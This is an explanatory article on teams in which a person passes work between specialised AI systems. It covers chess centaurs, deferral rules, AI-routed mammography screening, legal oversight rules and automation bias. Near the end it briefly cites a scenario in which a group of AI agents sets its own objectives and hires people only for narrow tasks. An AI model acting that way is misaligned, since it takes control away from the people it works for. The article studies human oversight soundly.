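# People as the Link Between Specialised AI Systems: How Such Teams Work and Where They Fail

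## What it means for a person to link AI systems

Some teams of people and AI consist of one person and several specialised AI systems that are not connected to each other, so the person has to carry the output of one system to the next. In a hypothetical case, a chemist looking for a less harmful solvent asks a language model for candidate compounds. She picks some of them and redraws them as molecular structures, the only input accepted by a second program, which predicts toxicity. The program returns a score for each structure. She then tells the language model that the first two candidates look harmful to the liver and asks for something similar without that drawback. Both systems have been used on the same problem, but the language model has received only the chemist's one-sentence account of the toxicity program's output.

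Each AI system in such a team is a *component*. A *human relay* is a person who passes one component's output to another component, changed or unchanged. A *handover* is a single transfer of information between a person and a component. The chemist's round trip took five handovers, counting her first question.

### Three layouts

The chemist's way of working is easy to confuse with two others.

In the *advice layout*, a person consults one AI and then acts. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) gives the standard example of a doctor who combines her own expertise with a model's predictions. Because only one AI is involved, the person has nothing to pass between systems.

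In the *relay layout*, everything that passes between components goes through the person. She may use the components in sequence, as the chemist did, or in parallel, putting the same question to two of them and comparing the answers.

In the *approval layout*, the components exchange results directly and a person gives approval at set points. The chemist's employer could use a short program that repeatedly sends the language model's candidates to the toxicity predictor and returns the scores. The chemist would then only have to approve the final compound before anyone ordered it.

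Some systems with a person in charge do not fit any of the three layouts exactly. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) describe a scenario in which a swarm of surveillance drones plans its own flight paths around a small military base and selects what to send to the base commander. The commander steps in when the drones detect an anomaly or cannot handle a situation. The drones exchange information directly, as in the approval layout, but in normal conditions they operate without anyone's permission.

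The phrase *human in the loop* covers any process that cannot continue at some point until a person acts or approves, so it does not separate these cases. The process waits for a relay at every handover, but for an approver only at the points the designers chose. For most of the flight, the process does not wait for the drone commander.

Most experiments on human-AI teams have used the advice layout, in which one AI advises one person. Their results are relevant to relays, because a relay also reads an AI's output and has to judge how far to believe it. But these experiments don't include a second AI system, so they don't cover how a relay restates one system's output for another, or how one system's error could become another's input.

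### The jobs of a relay

A person in the relay layout may do up to five jobs: carry, translate, select, check and decide.

Carrying means moving a result without altering it. A chess game from December 1996 suggests that the carrier may also need to bring the analysis behind the result, although the game involved only one program and so was not a true relay. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, considered a forceful pawn move against Viswanathan Anand but played something else, and the game ended in a draw after six hours. In the press room, Frederic Friedel, the founder of the chess software company ChessBase, was following the game with Kasparov's assistant and a program called Fritz, and their analysis showed that the pawn move won. As ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* (2010) retells it, Kasparov walked from the stage straight to Friedel, a chess amateur, and asked whether he could have won.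 Friedel named the move, but Kasparov had seen it and thought it failed, so the assistant had to dictate the critical lines as well. Friedel did not need to be a strong player for any of this.

Translating means restating a result in a form that the next component can use. The chemist did this twice, when she turned names into structures and when she turned scores into the phrase "harmful to the liver".

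Selecting means choosing among results. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that in human-plus-computer chess, the person usually contributed less by judging the position himself than by deciding which program to use when two gave conflicting advice (a program now makes that choice). Nothing has to pass between the programs for a person to select in this way. He becomes a relay in the full sense once he enters one program's move into the other to get a second evaluation.

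Checking means comparing a result with something outside it, such as the person's own knowledge or a reference work. The chemist checks when she notices that one of the suggested names does not belong to any real compound. People can select a result without checking it, by following whichever program has the better reputation, and they can check a result even when it is the only one they have.

Deciding means choosing whether to ask again, which component to use, when to stop and what to do in the world as a result.

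One person often does several of these jobs at once. If the language model listed five names and the chemist typed in three, she selected, translated and carried. If she left out the other two because they looked wrong, she also checked, though nobody could tell that from the record. The jobs are still worth separating because software can take over some and leave the rest to the person. In the approval layout, a program carries and translates, while the person makes the final decision and does whatever checking she has time for.

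An *orchestrator* assigns tasks to components and combines their results, and it can be a person or a program. The chemist is both a relay and an orchestrator. An assistant who only copied text between two windows on her instructions would be a relay but not an orchestrator.

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without instruction at each step. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, extend Russell and Norvig's definition, an entity that perceives its environment and acts rationally, to include abilities such as planning and reflecting on its own work. A component may be an agent, but a chess engine that evaluates one position and stops is not. Lou and colleagues also define human-AI teaming as work towards shared goals in which human and AI members coordinate their actions. In a relay, the person does all the coordinating,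 and a component such as the toxicity program has no information about why anyone runs it.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described a close partnership between people and computers before the machines for it existed. He expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers to do the routine work in between. He had some evidence for this division from tracking his own working hours in 1957, though he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once needed to compare six experimental measurements of how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures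 comparable, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds.

Licklider wanted the computer to do the translating that took up those hours. When a person relays work between AI systems, Licklider's division of labour can end up partly reversed, with the systems proposing and evaluating while the person copies and reformats. He distinguished symbiosis from "semi-automatic" systems, which were meant to be fully automatic but left their operators mainly with the functions that had proved infeasible to automate. One can ask which of the two descriptions better fits any given human relay.

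Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions one day, but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Based on that estimate, he allowed five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

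Kasparov tried the idea publicly in chess. The day after his draw with Anand in 1996, he told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that with a computer beside him he would have had the full winning line within five minutes, because he knew which move to enter. In 1998, a year after losing his match against IBM's computer Deep Blue, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a new format he called Advanced Chess, which gave each player a PC with the chess software of his choice. Kasparov wrote in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010 that the players no longer had to worry about tactical blunders and could concentrate on strategy, although the clock left them little time to consult the machine.

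The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 by his own account. ChessBase gives that score as 5–1, but Hartston (1998), in the newspaper column *Chess*, published in the weeks between the two matches, also gives 4–0. Kasparov concluded that the machine had nullified his advantage in calculation. This is plausible, since both players now had the same help with calculation, but ten games between two players are weak evidence for it.

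A year later, again in León and with computers on both sides, Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1. ChessBase attributes the margin to Karpov's inexperience at operating a computer. Cracraft (2003), in *Article*, reproduces a *New York Times* report that Anand spent ten minutes trying lines in which he gave up a piece to promote a pawn, until the program showed that one of them won. Anand chose which lines to examine, and the program evaluated them. These matches belong to the advice layout, since neither player carried anything from one program to another. Teams that ran several computers at once did not attract notice until a "freestyle" tournament in 2005.

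A team in which the person directs the work and makes the final choice is now called a *centaur*, after the mythical creature that is half man and half horse. People used the word for mixtures of human and machine long before computer chess, and there is no good support for the common claims that it comes from chess or that Kasparov coined it. O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, reported to the American Dialect Society's mailing list that chess players were using the term in an internet discussion group in December 2001, when one of them had to explain it to another. By 2003 ChessBase's website had a "Centaur Room" for people who wanted to play as a team with their computers. In a later message O'Toole listed examples of the older use, the earliest from a 1929 book by the novelist Booth Tarkington.

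Current usage of "centaur" varies. Weiss keeps the word for arrangements in which the human is in control and contrasts it with the *reverse centaur*, in which the AI drives the interaction. *Beyond Human and Machine* (2024), an article on the design of such systems, uses the term much more broadly and counts automated call-centre operators as centaurs, with people available for the harder calls. In the narrower sense, a person in the advice layout or the relay layout can be half of a centaur. Someone who pastes text from one window to another whenever a program prompts for it is also a relay, but "reverse centaur" would be a better name for that team.

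### Augmentation and synergy

There are two ways to measure whether such a team performs well. *Augmentation* is the team's gain over the person working alone. *Synergy* is the team's gain over either the person or the AI working alone, whichever scores higher. If H, A and T are the scores of the human, the AI and the team, augmentation is T − H and synergy is T − max(H, A).

Suppose that a person answers 70 per cent of a set of questions correctly, an AI answers 80 per cent, and the two together answer 77 per cent. Augmentation is then 7 points, because the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy is minus 3 points, because the pair does worse than the AI alone.

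A simple calculation shows how a team can score between the person alone and the AI alone. Assume that the two answer 100 yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 56 questions and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, where the AI is right 24 times and the person 14 times. If the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, its score depends on how well the person chooses between the answers in those 38 cases. Always choosing the AI's answer would give the team a score of 80. A team that scores 77 has a person who chose correctly 21 times, slightly better than chance. For synergy, the person would need to choose correctly at least 25 times, or in about two of every three disagreements. Perfect choices would give a score of 94. If the person and the AI tend to fail on the same questions, they disagree less often and the highest possible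 score is lower.

Weiss opens by stating that people and AI systems perform better together than alone. The imaginary team that scores 77 per cent does better than the person would alone, but not better than the AI would alone. On average, experiments have found augmentation, where the team outperforms the person alone, much more readily than synergy, where it outperforms both the person and the AI alone.

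The comparison is harder to set up when a team has several components. The team now has to outperform its strongest component, but in many relays no component can do the whole task. The toxicity program, for example, cannot propose a solvent, so it has no score to compare with the team's. A more informative test compares the chemist's team with a program that joins the same two components without her. If that program finds equally good solvents, her team's advantage over either component came from combining them, and she added nothing that the program could not.

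## Dividing work between a person and several AI systems

How much the chemist can add to her two programs depends on how she divides the work between them and herself. A team like hers can split a job by subtask, case or stage, or have several members answer the same question. Each arrangement requires something different from the person, and real teams often combine them.

### Four ways to split a job

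When a team splits work *by subtask*, every case passes through every member, and each member does a different part. The chemist's solvent search works this way. Neither of her two programs can do the other's job, so she doesn't need to know which is better. She has to get the handovers right, and every case involves several.

A team that splits work *by case* assigns each case entirely to one member. Suppose the chemist has 300 compounds to assess, and the toxicity program was trained mostly on common industrial chemicals. She could run the familiar structures through the program and send the unfamiliar ones to a toxicologist. This requires few handovers, but she has to sort the compounds before anyone knows the answers. *Routing* means deciding which component or person handles each case, and either a person or a program can do it.

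Work can also be divided into stretches of time. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) simulated a car that either a human driver or an automated one could control, with both drivers also simulated. A software manager chose a driver only when the car broke a set limit, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles, and that driver kept control until the next breach. Frequent changes of driver could hurt performance, so the manager's training penalised them. In some runs, the team scored up to about 187 per cent of what its better driver scored alone. Those gains came from teams whose drivers were fairly evenly matched.

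Splitting *by stage* means that one member proposes an answer and another verifies it. Mathematicians do this when they pair a language model with a formal prover, a system that writes proofs in a language that lets a program check every step. The split is worthwhile when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on one try in five, and its tries are independent, a perfect checker will find a right answer among ten tries about 89 per cent of the time.

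An imperfect checker is much less useful than a perfect one, especially on hard problems, where fewer proposals are right. For example, a checker might pass every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If one proposal in five is right, about 83 per cent of the answers it passes are right. If only one in fifty is right, the figure drops to 29 per cent.

With *parallel proposals*, several members answer the same question and the person picks one of the answers. The chemist does this if she asks two language models for a solvent and uses one of their suggestions. She then has to rely on her own judgement, because no other member checks the suggestions.

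### The deferral rule

For splitting by case there is an exact rule. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, considered a model that can either answer a case itself or defer it to a human expert. A second function, the rejector, looks at the case and makes that choice. If a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, this rule gives the fewest errors:

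defer case x if P(expert is right, given x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right, given x)

A case should go to the person when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. Suppose the toxicity program is right on 90 per cent of alcohols but only 60 per cent of fluorinated compounds, and the toxicologist is right on 80 per cent of both. The program should take the alcohols and the toxicologist the fluorinated compounds. On a list with equal numbers of each, the team scores 85 per cent, compared with 75 for the program alone and 80 for the toxicologist alone. The team achieves this synergy without either one correcting the other.

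Asking a person also takes time or money, so Mozannar and Sontag allow for a penalty for deferring. The rule then requires the person's chance of being right to exceed the model's by at least that penalty. If the penalty for asking a toxicologist is a quarter of the penalty for an error, the program keeps the fluorinated compounds, because her chance of being right about them is only 20 percentage points higher. Older work on models that can decline to answer used a fixed penalty and considered only the model's confidence. A model built that way can hand over cases that the person finds even harder.

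The expert may have information the model lacks, such as what a patient said in the room. The rejector still has to use the model's data alone to estimate how often the expert will be right.

Ideally the model would also learn to do well where the expert is weak. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of data. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the model can draw only straight boundaries. If the model trains on all the data, it is unlikely to separate the classes well in either group. If it trains together with the rejector, it can learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A person who links finished products usually can't arrange this, because a chess engine or a toxicity program was already trained without regard to her weaknesses.

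*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extends the rule to any number of experts. The model keeps a case if it is more likely to be right than every expert, and otherwise passes the case to the expert most likely to be right. The mathematics doesn't require the experts to be human, so a person working with several AI systems could use the same rule and give each case to whichever member of the team, herself included, is most likely to get it right.

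Those chances are hard to estimate. Estimates are *calibrated* if, for example, an expert is right in 70 per cent of the cases where the estimated chance is 70 per cent. Verma and colleagues show that one standard training method makes each expert's estimate depend on the other experts' outputs. It produces a raw output for each expert, then divides that output by one minus the sum of all the experts' outputs. Two experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time should both have a raw output of about 0.31. If the first output rises to 0.35 and the second does not change, the first expert's estimated chance becomes 102 per cent, which is impossible. The second expert's rises to 90 per cent, though that expert is no more accurate than before. A method that estimates each expert separately avoids both faults in theory, but Verma and colleagues found trade-offs in practice.

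They also prove that ideal training recovers the rule under either method, provided training can choose from all possible functions. Real models come from narrower families. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, within such a family, training with losses of the first type may miss an error-free division of work even when the family contains one.

The chemist's solvent search falls outside the rule altogether, because neither program can handle a whole case.

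### When two engines disagree

Similar arithmetic works when AI systems propose answers in parallel. Suppose two chess engines each find the right move in 80 per cent of positions. Both are right in 68 per cent, exactly one is right in 24 per cent and neither is right in 8 per cent. A person runs both, plays the move when they agree and picks one when they differ. If she picks the right engine in a share s of the positions where exactly one is right, she scores 68 + 24s per cent.

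With s at one half, she scores 80, which she could also get by tossing a coin or by always trusting the same engine, since each engine is right in 12 of those 24 positions. Choosing helps only if s is above one half. At two thirds she scores 84, and if she always chooses correctly she scores 92. She can get the remaining 8 per cent only by finding the move herself.

If both engines improve, as chess engines did after 2008, until each is right on 95 per cent of positions and both are right on 94, exactly one is right on only 2 per cent. Choosing perfectly between them would then make her right on 96 per cent, one point more than either engine alone. That point still matters in a long game. Over 40 moves, if errors are independent, it raises the chance of a game without a mistake from about 13 to 20 per cent. But she gets less than one useful disagreement per game on average, and must choose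 correctly in every one to get the full gain.

The choice is also harder when the engines are unequal. Suppose one is right on 90 per cent of positions, the other on 70 per cent, and both on the same 65 per cent. In every 100 positions, only the stronger engine is right in 25 and only the weaker in 5. The person choosing between them must pick correctly in 25 of those 30 positions, or 83 per cent, to do as well as she would by always following the stronger engine. Perfect choice would add five percentage points, but she would have to identify the five positions where only the weaker engine is right.

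A real player has less information than the player in these calculations. Two engines can disagree because both are wrong or because two moves are equally good, and she cannot tell from the screen whether her choice matters.

### Freestyle chess, 2005–2008

The best-known trial of this kind of teamwork was a series of eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, in which entrants could use computers without restriction during play. A person, a program or a centaur (a team of both) could enter. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur consistently finished first, although programs were by then stronger than any human.

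The 2005 event made the format famous. According to Kasparov's 2010 essay, two American amateurs with three computers won against a field that included grandmasters with their own machines. He credited the amateurs' skill at getting their computers to look very deeply into positions. He concluded more generally that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and also to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

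When its engines disagree, a team has to choose between their moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein report that players stress knowing the relative strengths of the person and the machine. Kasparov's account suggests a more active approach, in which a team with three computers can have them search the disputed moves further before it picks one. If the team enters one engine's move into another, it acts as a true relay and can settle some choices by checking them. That could raise s even if nobody on the team plays chess very well.

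One tournament win is weak evidence for a claim about process, though, and people can easily credit any winner with a better process afterwards. The comparison between strong and weak players has some further support. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), who found no correspondence between people's results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs. They speculated that technical skills, such as configuring the machine, mattered instead.

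Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers playing without people in the same years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, a chess program released in August 2013. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice. They came out slightly behind the computers on average error per move, which measures how much worse the played moves were by Stockfish's evaluation.

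Matching an engine's choice is not the same as playing well, so the first result is weaker evidence than its wide margin suggests. A team that consults several engines and plays the move most of them favour will probably match another engine often too, but its occasional mistakes could still be serious. The average-error comparison is also uneven, because the computers that did best on this measure generally had more time. Regan traces that result to one set of engine-against-engine matches, which allowed 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle games allowed between 60 and 90 minutes plus 15 to 30 seconds a move.

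Another reason for caution is that the judge rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did, although Regan argues that it can still detect differences in quality. Some freestyle entrants may also have been programs playing alone, so the 850 performances may not all be by centaurs. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3 as the judge, which could have favoured the freestyle teams, since many of them had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Regan therefore switched to Stockfish.

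On these figures, freestyle teams were competitive with the best computers of their day, but the figures don't establish that teams were generally better than a strong computer alone. The data also include nothing about how any team worked, so they can't be used to test the claim about process.

### Picking between two chess programs

To study selection alone, Shoresh and Loewenstein built a chess team with no person in it. The team combined Maia, which learned from human games and plays like a human at somewhat below master level, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two programs chose different moves, a selector decided which to play. The team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, with a draw counted as half a win.

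| Who played, or who chose when the two differed | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Random choice | between the two |
| Strong chess engine, looking one move deep | 47.8% |
| Strong chess engine, best result at any depth | 50.1% |
| Selector trained on game results | 54.4% |
| Approximate oracle | 79.9% |

The strong engine was a surprisingly poor selector. At its deepest setting it would have scored 94 per cent by playing its own moves, but when it chose for the team, the score never rose much above 50. Having to pick from two weaker players' suggestions explains only part of this, since the oracle had the same restriction and scored 80. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect a "curse of knowledge". The engine rates each move as if it will play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela will play it. It may therefore choose moves that need a brilliant follow-up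 the team won't find.

The trained selector received the board position but not the two suggested moves. It learned from the results of many games which program to rely on in which kinds of position. This supports part of Kasparov's claim, since knowing the team members proved more useful than superior knowledge of chess. But the selector had also learned some chess (it gave more weight to pieces under attack, for example), and Shoresh and Loewenstein think that a person who knew nothing about the game would probably fail.

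A person would also struggle to copy what the selector learned. The researchers described positions using features that a chess player would recognise, such as material and the number of available moves. A deep network using these features reached 47 per cent, but a simple weighted sum of them chose the same program every time, so such a rule of thumb would not have helped.

The gains shrank when Shoresh and Loewenstein paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. At the smallest gap in strength, both the engine and the trained selector still improved on Leela alone. At the two larger gaps neither did, although the oracle's score indicated considerable room for improvement. This is what the arithmetic for unequal engines would suggest. However, the oracle's score is not a realistic target, because the oracle simulated in advance how both programs and the opponent would play.

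All of this evidence is about choosing between two programs' moves, since neither program received anything from the other. The trained selector was also fitted to one pair of programs and one opponent. A freestyle team could do things that the selector couldn't, such as asking for more analysis or playing a move that neither program suggested.

### When software routes cases to people

In breast screening, a program can decide how many people look at a case. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a program could pick out the scans that need a second reader. The trial used only one AI system, so it did not involve people passing work between systems.

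In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, a program called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scans scored 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists first read these scans without the marks, then turned them on. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

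Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, compare breast cancer screening with and without AI in two groups of about 53,000 women each. The AI program sent 7.2 per cent of scans to two readers. Radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group (61,248) than in the control group (109,692). They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

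Finding more cancers at screening is not enough to show that a method misses fewer, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening does not find and which come to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This meets the trial's preset criterion of at most 20 per cent more interval cancers with AI, but it does not establish that AI reduced them. Screening with AI did catch a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5 per cent against 73.8. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless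 cancers.

The routing's share of the benefit is hard to determine because the program also highlighted suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so removing the second reader from most scans should, if anything, have reduced the number of cancers found. The additional detections probably came from the marks and the visible scores, and most of the saved work from the routing.

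The radiologists used their own judgement alongside the program. They were told to recall women whose scans were in roughly the riskiest 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women. A human reader made the decision on every scan, whereas under the deferral rule the model can decide a case alone.

A routing mistake is hard to notice because a low score removes the second reader who might have caught it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on past scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. The newer one raised the first figure to 93.5 per cent and left the second almost unchanged at 44.5, so the upgrade helped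 mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Many interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, so a second reader would not have found all of those that scored lower.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a different AI program as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, and any scan above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design is closer to parallel proposals, and it outperformed conventional reading. A low score from the program can't remove a reader, but two radiologists still have to read every scan.

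## Why people are kept as the link

In both Swedish screening studies, a person read every scan, even though a program also scored the scans. Teams that link several AI systems make a similar choice at every handover, since software could often do the transfer instead. They leave it to a person for six main reasons. Several can apply to the same handover, so a team that solves one problem, say by connecting two programs, may still need the person for another.

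### Missing connections

The chemist redraws compounds by hand only because nobody has connected her two programs. Her employer never considered whether a person should do it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that specialised agents with no way to communicate remain isolated systems, however skilled each one is.

A nuclear accident shows what can happen when such a gap is left to people. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the plant's automation received the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, but no display in the control room showed it. The operators had to infer the level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Believing that too much water was flowing, they shut off the emergency pumps. They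 had to work out information that another part of the plant already had, though they weren't relaying results between AI systems.

A missing connection between systems is a reason to keep a person as the link only until someone builds one, and whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how much time it would save. If a connecting program takes eight hours to write and each transfer by hand takes two minutes, the program saves time only after 240 transfers. For a single solvent search, the chemist is better off copying by hand. Common protocols for communication between agents reduce the work of connecting them, and so the number of transfers needed to justify it.

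### Access and confidentiality

Sometimes two systems would be easy to connect but must stay separate because neither is allowed to hold all the information. The chemist's employer might forbid her to send unpublished structures to an outside language model. She could still tell the model that a family of compounds is unsuitable, without saying which members she tested. She has permission to see the information in both systems, and she decides how much to pass from one to the other.

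Outside investigators of AI companies work under a similar restriction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined an incident at OpenAI, working on the company's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI redacted some of their report before publication, though the investigators state that, with exceptions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Although they were carrying findings from a company to the public rather than between AI systems, the case shows why an organisation may trust a few named people with records that it would not connect to anyone else's computer.

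Software can replace the person when the restriction is simple enough to write as a permission. Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent register a role, such as data analyst, that determines which databases it can query and which functions it can call. A gateway built on such roles could pass on a toxicity score and withhold the structure. It would have more trouble judging whether a harmless-looking summary gives away a trade secret, so a person may still have to read the summaries. This safeguard fails if the person habitually pastes in the whole record because it is quicker.

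### Context that nobody has written down

The chemist may know that the ventilation in one workshop is poor, or that her company has fallen out with a supplier. Neither program has this information, and she may not think to type it in until a candidate compound makes it relevant.

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a program that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The workers see its score when they decide which families to investigate, and their supervisors can overrule it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the program's errors. A plausible explanation is that they had information about the families that the program lacked. This example uses the advice layout with a single program, but the person in a relay brings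 the same kind of knowledge to each handover.

Working with the program can also change how people use what they know. Risk scores for defendants awaiting trial leave out some of the factors that a judge has to balance, and in theory the judge considers those as well. Green cites experiments with simulated cases in which judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they saw a risk assessment. Using the program may therefore narrow the broader judgement that people are kept to provide.

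The chemist's knowledge becomes less of a reason to keep her as the link when someone records it, or when a system can tell what to ask her. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects AI systems to learn what people generally approve of from sources such as news, fiction and law. A system would consult someone when it predicted that people would care about a choice but couldn't predict whether they would approve. The chemist would then answer occasional questions instead of handling every result. This works less well for preferences she discovers only during the work, since she may not know how much she minds a strong smell until the best candidate has one.

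### Physical work

Somebody still has to do the physical work, such as pouring a solvent. At Three Mile Island, the automatic systems could shut down a reactor within moments but could not clear a blocked pipe. Two maintenance workers were trying to clear one when they accidentally cut off the flow of water and triggered the shutdown.

People are no longer needed for physical handling once a machine can do it well enough at an acceptable price. Until then, the need for handling explains why a person does the physical step, but not why a person passes data between systems. If a chemist mixes a sample and an instrument measures it, the instrument can send its reading straight to the next program.

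Doing the physical work also doesn't put a person in charge. Tomašev and colleagues consider a group of agents that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. Such a person links the agents to the laboratory, but the team is a reverse centaur.

### Legal responsibility

Many governments have made human involvement a condition of using algorithms. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials must be free to use their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. The trend has continued in the United States. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review there as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

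The best-known rule in the first group is Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. With several exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Read literally, "solely" excludes any decision with human involvement from the rule, and Green warns that this rewards organisations for adding someone who approves everything. European regulators have since said in guidance that token involvement does not count. Canada's federal directive is stricter because it requires a human to make the final decision whenever the likely impact is high.

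These rules concern the decision at the end of a process, so an organisation could comply by adopting the approval layout. They are a reason to keep a person somewhere in the process, but not at every handover.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets out in more detail what an overseer should be able to do. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many of those used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Oversight has to be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, can build the measures in or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people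 in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

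The second item is unusual because it writes a finding from psychology into law. It is also modest, since the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 does not require anyone to show that aware overseers make fewer mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric.

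Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. According to the *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to other EU safety laws.

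Apart from the biometric rule, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output, and nothing in it requires anyone to carry results between systems. A chain of components connected by software could comply if someone competent can monitor, overrule and stop it. The strongest legal case for a human relay therefore comes from rules about who makes the decision, such as Canada's, but even those don't require a person to handle the earlier handovers.

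#### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

Green thinks that many oversight rules do harm. In his account, lawmakers worry that an algorithm is inaccurate, unfair or too rigid. They put a person in charge of its output instead of repairing or rejecting it, and this reassures the public enough for the agency to go ahead. If the person can't reliably spot the algorithm's errors, the original fault remains and now has official approval. The argument therefore depends on whether people can reliably spot those errors. Green reads the research as showing that they mostly can't, although nearly all of it concerns one person with one system.

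Green's main example is a criminal case from Wisconsin, *State v. Loomis*. Before sentencing the defendant, a court had seen his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed courts to use such scores as long as judges exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that scores are pointless if they may only accompany sentences judges would have passed anyway, but that to improve sentencing they have to change some sentences, which is what worried the Supreme Court.

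A score could properly decide a close case without deciding the others, so the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Still, it exposes the weakness of the court's reasoning in this case, where the court defended the program by saying it had made no difference.

#### The nearest person takes the blame

An oversight rule also names someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. That person can become what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

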